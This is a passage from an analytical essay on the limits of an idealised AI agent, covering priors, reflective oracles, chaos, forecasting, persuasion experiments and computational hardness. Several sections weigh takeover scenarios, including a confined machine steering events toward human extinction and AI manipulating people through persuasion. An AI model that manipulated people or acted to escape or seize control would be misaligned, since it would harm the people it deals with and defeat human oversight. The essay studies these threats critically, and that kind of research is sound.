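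The objection that only a contrived computer would produce a dogmatic prior depends on a definition of a natural computer, which is hard to give. We might require that a short translator let the suspect machine run programs written for a standard one, but with the numbers above, a four-bit translator is enough. The requirement also assumes that we have already chosen the standard machine.

Another reply is to make the agent explore more, since an agent learns only about the actions it tries. Changing the universal Turing machine matters much less for pure prediction, because a predictor sees the correct answer whatever it guessed, and the change adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter describe an algorithm called BayesExp that adds exploration, and its average shortfall from the best possible value shrinks to zero whatever the prior. But it must sometimes take actions that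 it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can even meet this standard by falling into a trap, since no agent in the trap could do better.

Extra exploration therefore does not always solve the problem, and the objection stands. It also applies to the ideal problem-solver, because the probability of success given the evidence, $P(G\mid E,a)$, has no definite value without a prior.

### An agent inside its world

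Hutter's model, AIXI, gives the agent and its environment separate computers, and neither can read the other's working memory. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. A real machine runs on hardware that its actions can affect, and its world may also contain devices that react to its predictions.

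David Wolpert, co-author of the no-free-lunch theorems, showed that such devices limit prediction. According to *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026), his result is that any finite predicting device can face a physical situation that forces its prediction to be false. The paper proposes a laboratory version in which a predictor receives a complete description of an experiment and must predict which of two detectors will register a photon. A controller inside the experiment runs the same predictor, reads its answer and adjusts the optics so that the photon goes to the other detector.

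The predictor is wrong whichever detector it names, because its forecast reaches the controller in time to affect where the photon goes. A cleverer predictor would fail for the same reason. Chaos and missing data don't cause the error, and neither does quantum randomness, since in the ideal case the photon always goes where the controller sends it. An outsider who seals the same forecast in an envelope can get it right. Wani and colleagues therefore recommend designs that keep the forecast from reaching the controls during a run.

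Two agents cannot both predict each other correctly and both defy the predictions. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If each player could foresee the other's choice and make the winning reply, the coins would have to both match and differ, so at least one of the forecasts must be wrong. More generally, if Ann finds out what Ben has predicted she will do and does the opposite, Ben's prediction was wrong.

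### Reflective oracles

Trying to predict an equal by simulation also fails. If Ann's program simulates Ben's and Ben's simulates Ann's, each simulation contains another and neither finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) introduced a solution, and *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) developed it further. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly $p$, it may answer at random.

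Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one-half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let $y$ be the probability that the oracle says yes, so the program outputs 1 with probability $1-y$. If $1-y$ were greater than one-half, the oracle would have to say yes every time, making $y=1$ and $1-y=0$. If $1-y$ were less than one-half, it would have to say no every time, making $1-y=1$. Both cases are contradictory, so $y=\tfrac12$. The oracle satisfies the rules by choosing its answer with a fair coin toss, and the program outputs 1 half the time. The oracle gets this probability right without predicting which number the program will output.

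The "grain of truth" in the title is the requirement that an agent's prior give some weight to what the other agents actually do. This requirement is hard to meet when the agents are equally capable. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the only strategies are to cooperate until a chosen round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and to defect from then on. The best reply to any beliefs about such opponents is also one of these strategies. If tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is allowed too, the best reply may be a strategy outside the set. AIXI has the same problem with other AIXIs, because it considers only computable candidates and is not itself computable.

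Leike and colleagues constructed a class of strategies that contains all the computable ones and also the best replies to beliefs about the class. If ideal agents of this kind all know the game, they can play a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, each then correctly predicts that the other will show heads half the time, and neither can outsmart the other. The construction uses a reflective oracle, which no computer can implement exactly. But a program can give answers that get ever closer to those of one such oracle, although nobody can tell at a given moment how close they are.

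A dogmatic prior can again do harm when the agents must also learn what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe a game of matching pennies in which one player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always shows heads. Each could do better, but doesn't try because it expects to be punished. Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this. Such an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. The randomness makes it explore, and Leike and colleagues prove that a group of such agents comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium.

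In later work, the agent also has beliefs about its own behaviour. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to build an agent whose beliefs about its own policy are consistent. Wyeth and Hutter tried the more direct approach of applying the simplicity prior to actions and observations together. Some sequences of actions prevent the resulting agent from ever reliably learning that an environment echoes its last action. The proof of this has an adversary choose the actions, and the agent might never choose them itself. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 lets the agent learn any deterministic environment.

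Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further and let an agent treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of a program play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Classical game theory recommends defecting, because it scores more whatever the other copy does. An agent that treats its choice as evidence expects its copy to do as it does, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. If the other player is only similar, and makes the same choice with probability $s$, the agent calculates that cooperating scores $3s$ on average and defecting $5-4s$, so it cooperates when $s$ exceeds 5/7. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior supports this reasoning, because a world with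 two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. Philosophers still dispute whether an agent should count its choice as evidence in this way, so "the best choice" is ambiguous in such cases even when the prior is fixed.

### Where a best agent exists

A single agent facing an environment outside itself has a best policy once its prior is fixed and a few mild conditions hold. Leike and Hutter state these conditions: finitely many actions and observations, rewards within fixed bounds, and a discount that keeps the total value of the future finite. Two such agents with different priors can act differently on the same evidence without either making a mistake.

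For some classes of problem, the prior stops mattering in the long run. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, if a single policy eventually achieves the best possible average reward in every environment of a class, then so does an agent that averages over that class. This result applies to slot machines with unknown odds, repeated games and sequence prediction, but not to the two buttons, because the agent can't undo its first press.

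A best agent also exists among those that a limited computer can run. There are fewer than $2^{l+1}$ programs of at most $l$ bits, so for a given prior, computer and time limit per move, at least one of the programs that keep to the time limit must have the highest expected reward at the outset. That program may be mediocre at chess, and finding it may take far longer than running it. Still, it is a coherent ideal, unlike an agent that does best in every possible world or one whose forecasts come true even when a machine reads them and does the opposite.

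## What cannot be known or predicted

An agent with a suitable prior and unlimited computing power still depends on its evidence. Suppose an underground cable has 1,000 segments, one of which is broken. An engineer can test the cable at any joint, and the test shows which side of the joint the break is on. If she always tests the middle of the remaining stretch, she will find the break in at most ten tests. Someone who works from one end may need 999. That difference is entirely due to cleverness, but no method can guarantee finding the break in nine tests, because nine tests with two possible results each have only $2^9=512$ combinations, too few to tell 1,000 segments apart.

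The same limit applies to the ideal problem-solver. It may not know the laws that govern its surroundings, or it may know them perfectly but be unable to measure the present precisely enough to predict the future.

### The falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, claimed that a superintelligence could learn a great deal from very little data. In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that encodes a picture, and a new picture follows every ten years. People with an average IQ of 140 work out much of the physics of the senders' universe from the first few pictures. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. He adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis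 under direct consideration" by the third frame, though it might rank Newton's theory higher.

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replies that a machine could not establish even Newton's theory from the frames. It could learn a lot from the first few. By comparing two frames of a slowly turning apple, it might infer that there are solid objects in three dimensions, and a third frame could suggest acceleration. But a 21st frame would add little to the first 20.

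In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about $2.7\times10^{-12}$ newtons. In ten seconds this would move each apple about a billionth of a metre, roughly the width of a dozen atoms. (The figure in titotal's post is about ten times smaller because of an error in converting force to acceleration.) A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. The webcam would show two apples falling side by side without approaching each other, which seems to count against the idea that masses attract. To keep that idea, the machine would have to suppose that an object about $10^{25}$ times as heavy as an apple is out of view. A simpler explanation would be that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, or that the ground pulls on everything with a constant force.

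The post also gives readers a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass to study, and only later reveals that both are computer graphics. The software that made them contains neither theory of gravity, so anyone who deduced general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world they came from.

Part of the disagreement is about what it means to consider a hypothesis. Listing one takes no evidence at all, and AIXI has every computable hypothesis on its list before it observes anything. Relying on a hypothesis takes evidence that favours it over its rivals. For two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and evidence $E$, the rule is

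$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}.$$

Let $H_1$ be general relativity and $H_2$ Newton's theory. At 30 frames a second, an apple released at the first frame has fallen about 2 centimetres by the third. Near the Earth's surface, relativity changes Newton's predictions by about one part in a billion, so over this distance the two theories differ by less than the width of an atom. The webcam would record the same pixels either way. The last fraction is therefore 1, so the odds remain equal to the prior odds. Suppose relativity takes 100 more bits to state than Newton's theory (an invented figure). Under a simplicity prior, the odds against relativity start at $2^{100}$ to 1 and stay there after a million frames.

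Yudkowsky acknowledges that one more bit of data cannot, on average, eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. He stresses that human scientists are nowhere near this limit, which is plausible. But a bit unrelated to the question eliminates nothing, and the apple is a poor illustration because the frames contain almost nothing that helps to choose between the two theories.

Physicists found the evidence elsewhere. Mercury's orbit turns by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and the Sun bends the light of stars behind it by about a two-thousandth of a degree. To measure the attraction between two masses in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. A machine with the same information could work out the laws of physics much faster than people did, as titotal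 accepts, but it would still need the experiments.

### Pinball and the weather

Knowing the laws of physics is not always enough to predict what will happen. Jeffrey Heninger demonstrated this with a simplified game of pinball in a piece for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Three disks of radius $R=2$ cm stand in a triangle, with gaps of $L=5$ cm between them. The ball rolls without friction and bounces perfectly, so simple geometry determines its path. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks as long as possible.

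Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that misses the centre by a distance $b$. It hits the surface at an angle $\theta$, where $b=R\sin\theta$, and the bounce changes its direction by $2\theta$. Now imagine a second ball on a parallel path a tiny distance $db$ to one side. Its angle differs by $d\theta=db/(R\cos\theta)$, which is at least $db/R$. After the bounce, the two paths diverge at an angle of $2\,d\theta$. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

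$$2L\,d\theta\;\geq\;\frac{2L}{R}\,db\;=\;5\,db.$$

Each bounce therefore multiplies an error in the ball's position by five or more. If the error starts at $10^{-10}$ metres, about the width of an atom, it grows to at least $5^{12}\times10^{-10}$ metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one path leads to the centre of a disk, the other misses it.

Better instruments help very little. If the player can measure the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre, the error in the predicted position is larger than the disks by the fourth bounce. Measuring to atomic precision, which is a million times finer, delays this by only eight bounces.

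Heninger argues that quantum mechanics rules out anything better than atomic precision, but this is too strict for an object as heavy as a pinball. Under the uncertainty principle, the more precisely we fix an object's position, the less precisely we can fix its velocity, but the effect shrinks as mass increases. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the principle alone would let us predict about 22 bounces. Vibration and tiny irregularities in the disks would presumably spoil the forecast sooner. Either way, the limit is low, and more intelligence would not raise it.

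Systems in which small errors grow exponentially like this are called chaotic, and the weather is the standard example. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), nobody can predict the weather more than about ten days ahead. Beyond that, a detailed simulation does worse than the historical average for the place and season. The average is still useful to a farmer, who can't know whether it will rain on a particular day next July but can safely assume that July will be warmer than January.

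### Steering instead of predicting

Heninger concludes that chaos limits how well any intelligence can play pinball. But he also describes how professionals catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, and avoid the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. They score well without predicting 12 bounces, so the limit on forecasting the ball's path does not limit the score.

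The best answer to the argument from chaos is that an agent that can act may not need a long forecast. Suppose a machine can nudge the ball before every bounce and measure its position to a tenth of a millimetre. Suppose also, for simplicity, that errors grow exactly fivefold per bounce. Each correction leaves an error of at most 0.1 mm, which grows to at most 0.5 mm by the next disk, where the machine corrects it again. The error never exceeds 0.5 mm, however long the game lasts. Without the nudges, the same machine couldn't predict the fourth bounce.

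The machine has to make these corrections in time, though. If it misses three in a row, the error grows from 0.5 mm to more than 6 cm, and the machine loses control of the ball. People can influence the weather to some extent, for example by seeding clouds, but AI Impacts points out that controlling it would likewise require daily adjustments as new errors grow.

In a chaotic system, a tiny push now can have a huge effect later, but to steer the system the agent has to know which push to give. A small disturbance of the air might prevent a storm a month later or cause one, and knowing which would require the month-long forecast that chaos rules out.

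AI Impacts uses chaos to argue against a kind of story about superintelligence. In the story, a confined machine makes a remark that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, and a long chain of consequences ends with factories that kill everyone. No intelligence could plan this, because some link in the chain will be chaotic and the machine has no way to correct the errors. The objection is much weaker against a machine that stays in contact with people, sees how they respond and adjusts its plan.

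An agent can also choose a plan that works whatever happens. Suppose a couple are planning an outdoor wedding six months away, with a one-in-three chance of rain. Renting a marquee costs £1,000, and rain without one would do £5,000 of damage. Going without has an expected cost of about £1,667, so they should rent the marquee, and then the forecast no longer matters. A perfect forecast before they rented would still save them £667 on average, because they would need the marquee only a third of the time.

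Neither approach works for every problem. Some choices are final and have no safe option, like the one between the two buttons in the previous section. Steering also requires feedback that shows which way to correct. A wrong guess at a safe's random code, or at the key to a well-encrypted message, gives no sign of how close it was.

### Planning for the long term

Chaos limits how accurate some forecasts can be, however intelligent the forecaster. If people are already close to the limit in the skills that matter most, even an ideal problem-solver would have only a small advantage over them.

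In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman expect diminishing returns to intelligence in long-term strategy, because the further ahead anyone looks, the closer the best possible forecast comes to a simple rule of thumb. They have in mind strategies whose results take years to judge, such as those of a company or a country. They expect AI to excel at work that others can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a computer program. They wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model, but they assumed that AI would surpass people in many fields, including software engineering and parts of science.

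They conclude that the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals and humans who have AI tools for short-term tasks, not between an AI and unaided humans. They picture two firms, one run entirely by AI and one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and doubt that the AI-run firm would have a decisive advantage.

Barak and Edelman cite test scores from Swedish army entrance examinations. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 above and members of parliament 0.7, although both groups earned more than the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, we would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above average.

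The Swedish figures only weakly support a claim about superintelligence. Voters and company boards don't select leaders for test scores alone, and charisma or connections may compensate for a lower score. AI Impacts makes a similar point and adds that good rules of thumb are themselves hard to find. It reads the argument as showing that the gap between humans and a superintelligence may be smaller than people expect, but not that it is close to zero. The data also cover only the range of human ability, so they can't show how a mind far outside that range would perform.

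A planner can gain a large long-term advantage from many small short-term ones. If two firms start at the same size and one makes decisions that help it grow 1 percent faster each month, it will be about 3.3 times as large as its rival after ten years ($1.01^{120}\approx3.3$), even if neither firm forecasts anything beyond the coming month.

Barak and Edelman could answer that the human-led firm would have the same short-term AI tools and so would make equally good monthly decisions. They do argue that engineers may be able to extract such tools from an AI with long-term goals. Their case therefore depends less on chaos than on whether people can benefit from short-term AI while still making the decisions. If the human executive slows the firm down or rejects good advice, the all-AI firm keeps its monthly advantage.

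### Forecasting

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor claim that people are close to the best possible performance in some important skills, which supports their wider view that people can keep power and control over AI. They accept that machines easily beat people at chess because people are slow. But they think that many other tasks have a high "irreducible error", or error that comes from inherent randomness, and that human performance is "essentially near that limit". They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical reply, quotes the passage.

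A common way of scoring forecasts makes the idea precise. Let an event have probability $p$, and suppose that a forecaster gives it probability $f$. The penalty is the squared difference between $f$ and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average penalty is

$$p(1-p)+(f-p)^2.$$

If $p=0.7$, the best possible forecast has an average penalty of 0.21, and a forecast of 0.6 has an average penalty of 0.22. Better judgement can remove only the extra 0.01.

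But $p$ depends on the evidence. A candidate's chance of winning might be 70 percent given the published polls and 95 percent given the early returns as well. For someone who has seen both, the irreducible part of the error is less than 0.05. So people may be near the limit for the evidence they normally use, and a machine that reads far more could still do better. Nobody can look up the true value of $p$, so we can't easily tell how much of an expert's error is irreducible. Go masters similarly underestimated how far they were from perfect play until a stronger player came along.

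*AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that people had reached about 40 percent accuracy in predicting protein structures before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 percent. This is a good reason to doubt that a plateau in human performance marks the limit of what is possible. The example is less relevant to predicting elections, because a protein's structure already exists, while voters may not yet have decided.

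The Forecasting Research Institute's comparisons of human and machine forecasts are more relevant. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that, in these comparisons, language models have overtaken the median member of the public but remain about 20 percent behind superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. The institute estimates that the models will catch up by about mid-2027 if progress continues at a constant rate.

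The reply is premature in treating this as a sign that events are already refuting Narayanan and Kapoor. They predicted that AI would not clearly beat trained people, and on these figures it has not. Extending the trend in a straight line can't settle the question either, because doing so assumes there is no ceiling. If the models pull well ahead of the superforecasters, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong about forecasting, but if several generations of models stall at about the superforecasters' level, the case for a ceiling will be much stronger.

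### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about manipulation, and point out that greater intelligence can be of little help, as when a person tries to talk a dog out of a bone.

The best evidence on expert persuaders comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. The paper reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human or an AI. A control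 group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders were skilled and had strong incentives to do well. One group was made up of the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was made up of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of the debaters later returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The table shows how far each group shifted opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI shifted it.

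| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last lead is the gap between the coached debaters and the AI in the same experiment, where the AI's results were slightly higher than its overall average.) In the experiments with debaters and laypeople, Hackenburg and colleagues found no person whose estimated effect exceeded the AI's average.

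These results show that text can be more persuasive than expert humans made it, but not that the AI was cleverer in the sense that matters for the ideal problem-solver, which requires equal time. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

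The amount of information seems to explain the difference. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. The tie under equal conditions fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since they already accept that people are slow. But it doesn't prove that both persuaders have reached a limit. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade by providing information, and another approach might work better in 50 words.

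Chaos might also limit persuasion. AI Impacts argues that small differences in neuron activity can grow so fast that even a near-perfect copy of a brain would diverge from the original within about a second. If so, a superintelligence could not rehearse a conversation on a simulated copy of its target, and people might be harder to manipulate than some writers fear. But the AI in the experiments moved average opinion without simulating anyone's brain. It only needed arguments that tend to work, and it could respond to each reply as it came.

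When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. A persuader who wanted a lasting change might have to keep returning, much as the machine has to keep correcting the ball. Hackenburg and colleagues have not tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

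In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. This is a change in behaviour as well as opinion, but a poor test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. They had already objected to an earlier experiment of this kind, with £20 at stake, because people often give to charity of their own accord. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites cases in which people came to serious harm after long conversations with chatbots. Those cases are closer to the prediction, but without a comparison group they can't show whether a skilled human manipulator would have had less influence.

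## Preparing for every contingency and reacting at once

By definition, the ideal problem-solver has a response ready for every contingency and reacts without delay. Taken literally, this describes a machine that looks up each move in a table completed in advance. For all but the shortest tasks, that table would be too large to fit in the universe. A real machine must therefore work out most of its responses when it needs them, which takes time.

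### The size of the table

Suppose a machine checks once a second whether a light is on or off, then chooses an action. There are two possible histories after one second, four after two seconds and $2^{300}$ after 300 seconds, which is about $2\times10^{90}$. The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. A table listing an action for every possible five-minute history would have to store about 20 billion entries on each atom.

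A table for conversation would be far larger. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined one for the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Programmers list every hour-long conversation in which one side always responds sensibly. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It does the same after each further remark, using only the conversations that match everything said so far. With 100 sentences an hour and $10^{15}$ meaningful choices for each, there are $10^{1500}$ strings of sentences to consider.

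The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a more careful count in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). Using 10,000 common words and messages of limited length, he estimated that the judge could choose from about $10^{367}$ messages in a single turn. He put the total for 50 exchanges at about $10^{17,500}$, though raising his single-turn figure to the 50th power gives $10^{18,350}$. He also pointed out that such a table is a strategy in the game theorist's sense, a complete plan for one side.

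Stuart Shieber's *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) concludes that no machine can pass the Turing test from memorised answers. Block can accept this, because he used such a machine to attack a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible.

### Whether the table would be clever

Block thinks that his machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but his games are no evidence that he is clever.

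McDermott replies that nobody would have to write the table by hand. An automatic procedure could start from a program that models a human mind, work out the program's answer to every possible history, and store the results. If the original program could think, he sees no easy way to deny that the table can too, since it is only a faster version of the program. *Behaviorism and psychologism* also criticises Block, but argues that the machine's use of language, not its inner workings, reveals its lack of intelligence.

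This dispute matters less for the ideal problem-solver, because Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, while cleverness, as defined at the start, depends only on how good the choices are. The tables of chess endings described earlier give perfect moves, and knowing that the tables don't think doesn't help an opponent.

A huge lookup table saves a machine time when it has to act only because its makers used time and memory beforehand. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) compares such a table to cheating, because the programmer has already packed the computation into the code. The makers also had to foresee the question. Block admits that a machine with old recordings could not discuss this week's news, and suggests that it could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has missed the past 25 years.

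### Replacing the table with a rule

A general rule can often replace a table. In the earlier game of removing one or two counters, a player could memorise the right move for every number up to a million, but it is easier to remember the rule to leave a multiple of three. With the rule, however, the player has to divide by three at every turn.

Most tables have no such short rule. If each of the $2^{300}$ histories calls for one of two actions, there are $2^{2^{300}}$ possible tables. But there are fewer than $2^{L+1}$ programs of at most $L$ bits, so programs of up to a trillion bits could reproduce only a vanishingly small share of the tables. A short rule can replace the table only if the right responses follow a pattern.

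Human conversation presumably follows rules far more compact than a list of every possible exchange, since people manage it with about $10^{11}$ neurons. Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), imagines such a list, covering all exchanges of up to $10^{20}$ bits, a generous limit on what two people would ever say to each other. Because the list is finite, some program could in principle respond as a person would. Anyone who thinks machines can't do this must argue that every such program would be impossibly large or slow, or too hard to find, which nobody has proved.

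An answer can be hard to compute even when the evidence determines it. In an example Aaronson borrows from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, many people can quickly confirm that $43\times37=1591$, but few can quickly name the prime factors of 1591, although the answer expresses the same fact. An agent that immediately knew every consequence of what it knew would find both questions equally easy. Philosophers call this ability logical omniscience, and a machine with a ready response to every contingency would need something very close to it.

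### Having enough different actions

Knowing the right response doesn't help a machine that can't carry it out. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby made this precise in his law of requisite variety. Suppose a machine tries to keep a room at a fixed temperature. Each day the weather shifts the temperature by one of four amounts, and the machine has only two settings, one that warms the room by 3 degrees and one that cools it by 3. The table shows how far the room ends up from the target.

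| Shift from the weather | With heating | With cooling |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −1 | −7 |
| −2 | +1 | −5 |
| +2 | +5 | −1 |
| +4 | +7 | +1 |

The best policy is to heat on the first two kinds of day and cool on the others, which leaves the room one degree too cold or too warm. No policy can produce the same temperature every day. Within each column all the entries differ, so a given temperature can result from at most one kind of weather per setting. With two settings, one temperature can cover at most two of the four kinds of weather. In general, if a given response never turns two different disturbances into the same outcome, then

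$$\text{number of outcomes}\;\geq\;\frac{\text{number of disturbances}}{\text{number of responses}}.$$

Four settings of +4, +2, −2 and −4 would let this machine hit the target every day, but a perfect weather forecast would not help it. The law is less restrictive when one action suits several situations, as renting a marquee for a wedding does whether or not it rains. The shortage of settings also doesn't matter if the occupants can tolerate an error of one degree. Still, an ideal problem-solver with too few available actions will fail at tasks that a less clever agent with more of them finds easy.

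### What hard problems rule out

Some problems take so much computing that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. A travelling salesman, for example, wants the shortest round trip through a set of cities. For 20 cities there are about $6\times10^{16}$ possible routes, and a computer checking a billion a second would need nearly two years to try them all. With one more city, it would need more than 38 years.

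In complexity theory, a problem is in the class P if some program can solve every case in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution, such as a completed Sudoku grid, in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most experts believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that no NP-hard problem can be solved in polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

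If they are right, no computer program can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, however clever its designer. That conflicts with a literal reading of the two stipulations. But it implies little about particular cases, and it doesn't rule out good approximations to the salesman's best route. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, reports exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007, researchers had found a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible.

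A clever solver can also notice structure that makes a particular case easy. Aaronson describes giving a program a logical formula encoding the question of whether 1,001 pigeons can fit into 1,000 holes, at most one to a hole. The standard programs of the time would have tried one arrangement after another, and the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. A person who understands the question can see that the answer is no, because there are more pigeons than holes.

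McDermott nevertheless argued against runaway growth in machine intelligence on the grounds that, if P and NP differ, no method of building better machines can keep working without limit. He also pointed out that endless improvements can add up to little. If a machine's ability starts at 100 and rises by 10, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, it never reaches 120.

In *The Singularity*, a reply to McDermott and other critics, the philosopher David Chalmers says that his argument for such growth never relied on one method working forever. He argues that more intelligent machines could find new methods, and that it would be very surprising if evolution had already come close to the best possible mind. This answers the argument from complexity, because the distinction between P and NP doesn't tell us how far above human ability the limit lies. Gwern quotes Aaronson making a similar point, that robots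 would only need better imperfect methods than ours to defeat humanity, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

Some evidence suggests that extra computing brings diminishing returns. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) describes a test in which the chess program Stockfish chose moves in 100 unfinished games, with limits on how many board positions it could examine. The benchmark was the move it chose after examining $2^{34}$ positions, which took about four hours. Stockfish was no more likely to find the benchmark move after examining $2^{30}$ positions than after $2^{23}$, although $2^{30}$ is 128 times as many.

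The test measures how much one program gains by searching more, not how much a player gains by being cleverer. DeepMind's AlphaZero decisively beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match while examining far fewer positions per second, because it was better at judging which ones mattered. Small advantages can also add up, and the same paper estimates that a player who finds a better move only 5 percent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 percent of games.

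### Secret keys and one-time pads

Codes show the difference between a problem that takes too much computing and one that no amount of computing can solve. Many modern ciphers scramble a message with a secret key of 128 random bits, which gives $2^{128}$ possible keys, or about $3.4\times10^{38}$. For a message of ordinary length, almost certainly only the right key will turn the scrambled text into something readable, so the scrambled text is enough to identify the key. A computer that tried $10^{18}$ keys a second would take about ten trillion years to try them all, but a mind with unlimited computing power could read the message at once.

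A one-time pad is safe even against that mind. The sender and receiver share a random list of numbers as long as the message, keep it secret and use it only once. The sender moves each letter forward in the alphabet by the next number on the list, going back to A after Z. Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts DVB. If the numbers were 5, 17 and 9, the message was YES. If they were 16, 21 and 3, it was NAY. Every other three-letter message also fits some list, and all lists are equally likely. In symbols, for any message $M$ and intercepted text $C$,

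$$P(M\mid C)=P(M).$$

The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that the intercepted text reveals nothing about the message except its length. The ideal problem-solver could still guess the message from context or try to steal the list.

Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2025), an essay on an investment firm's blog, argues that hard problems limit every mind and suggests using them to build barriers around AI. The general point is sound, but NP-hardness is not enough to make such a barrier secure. It means only that some cases are hard, whereas a cipher needs almost every random key to be hard to find. Attackers may also avoid the hard problem. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency has intercepted computers in the post to implant bugs, and stolen keys instead of calculating them.

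### The speed of thought and the speed of light

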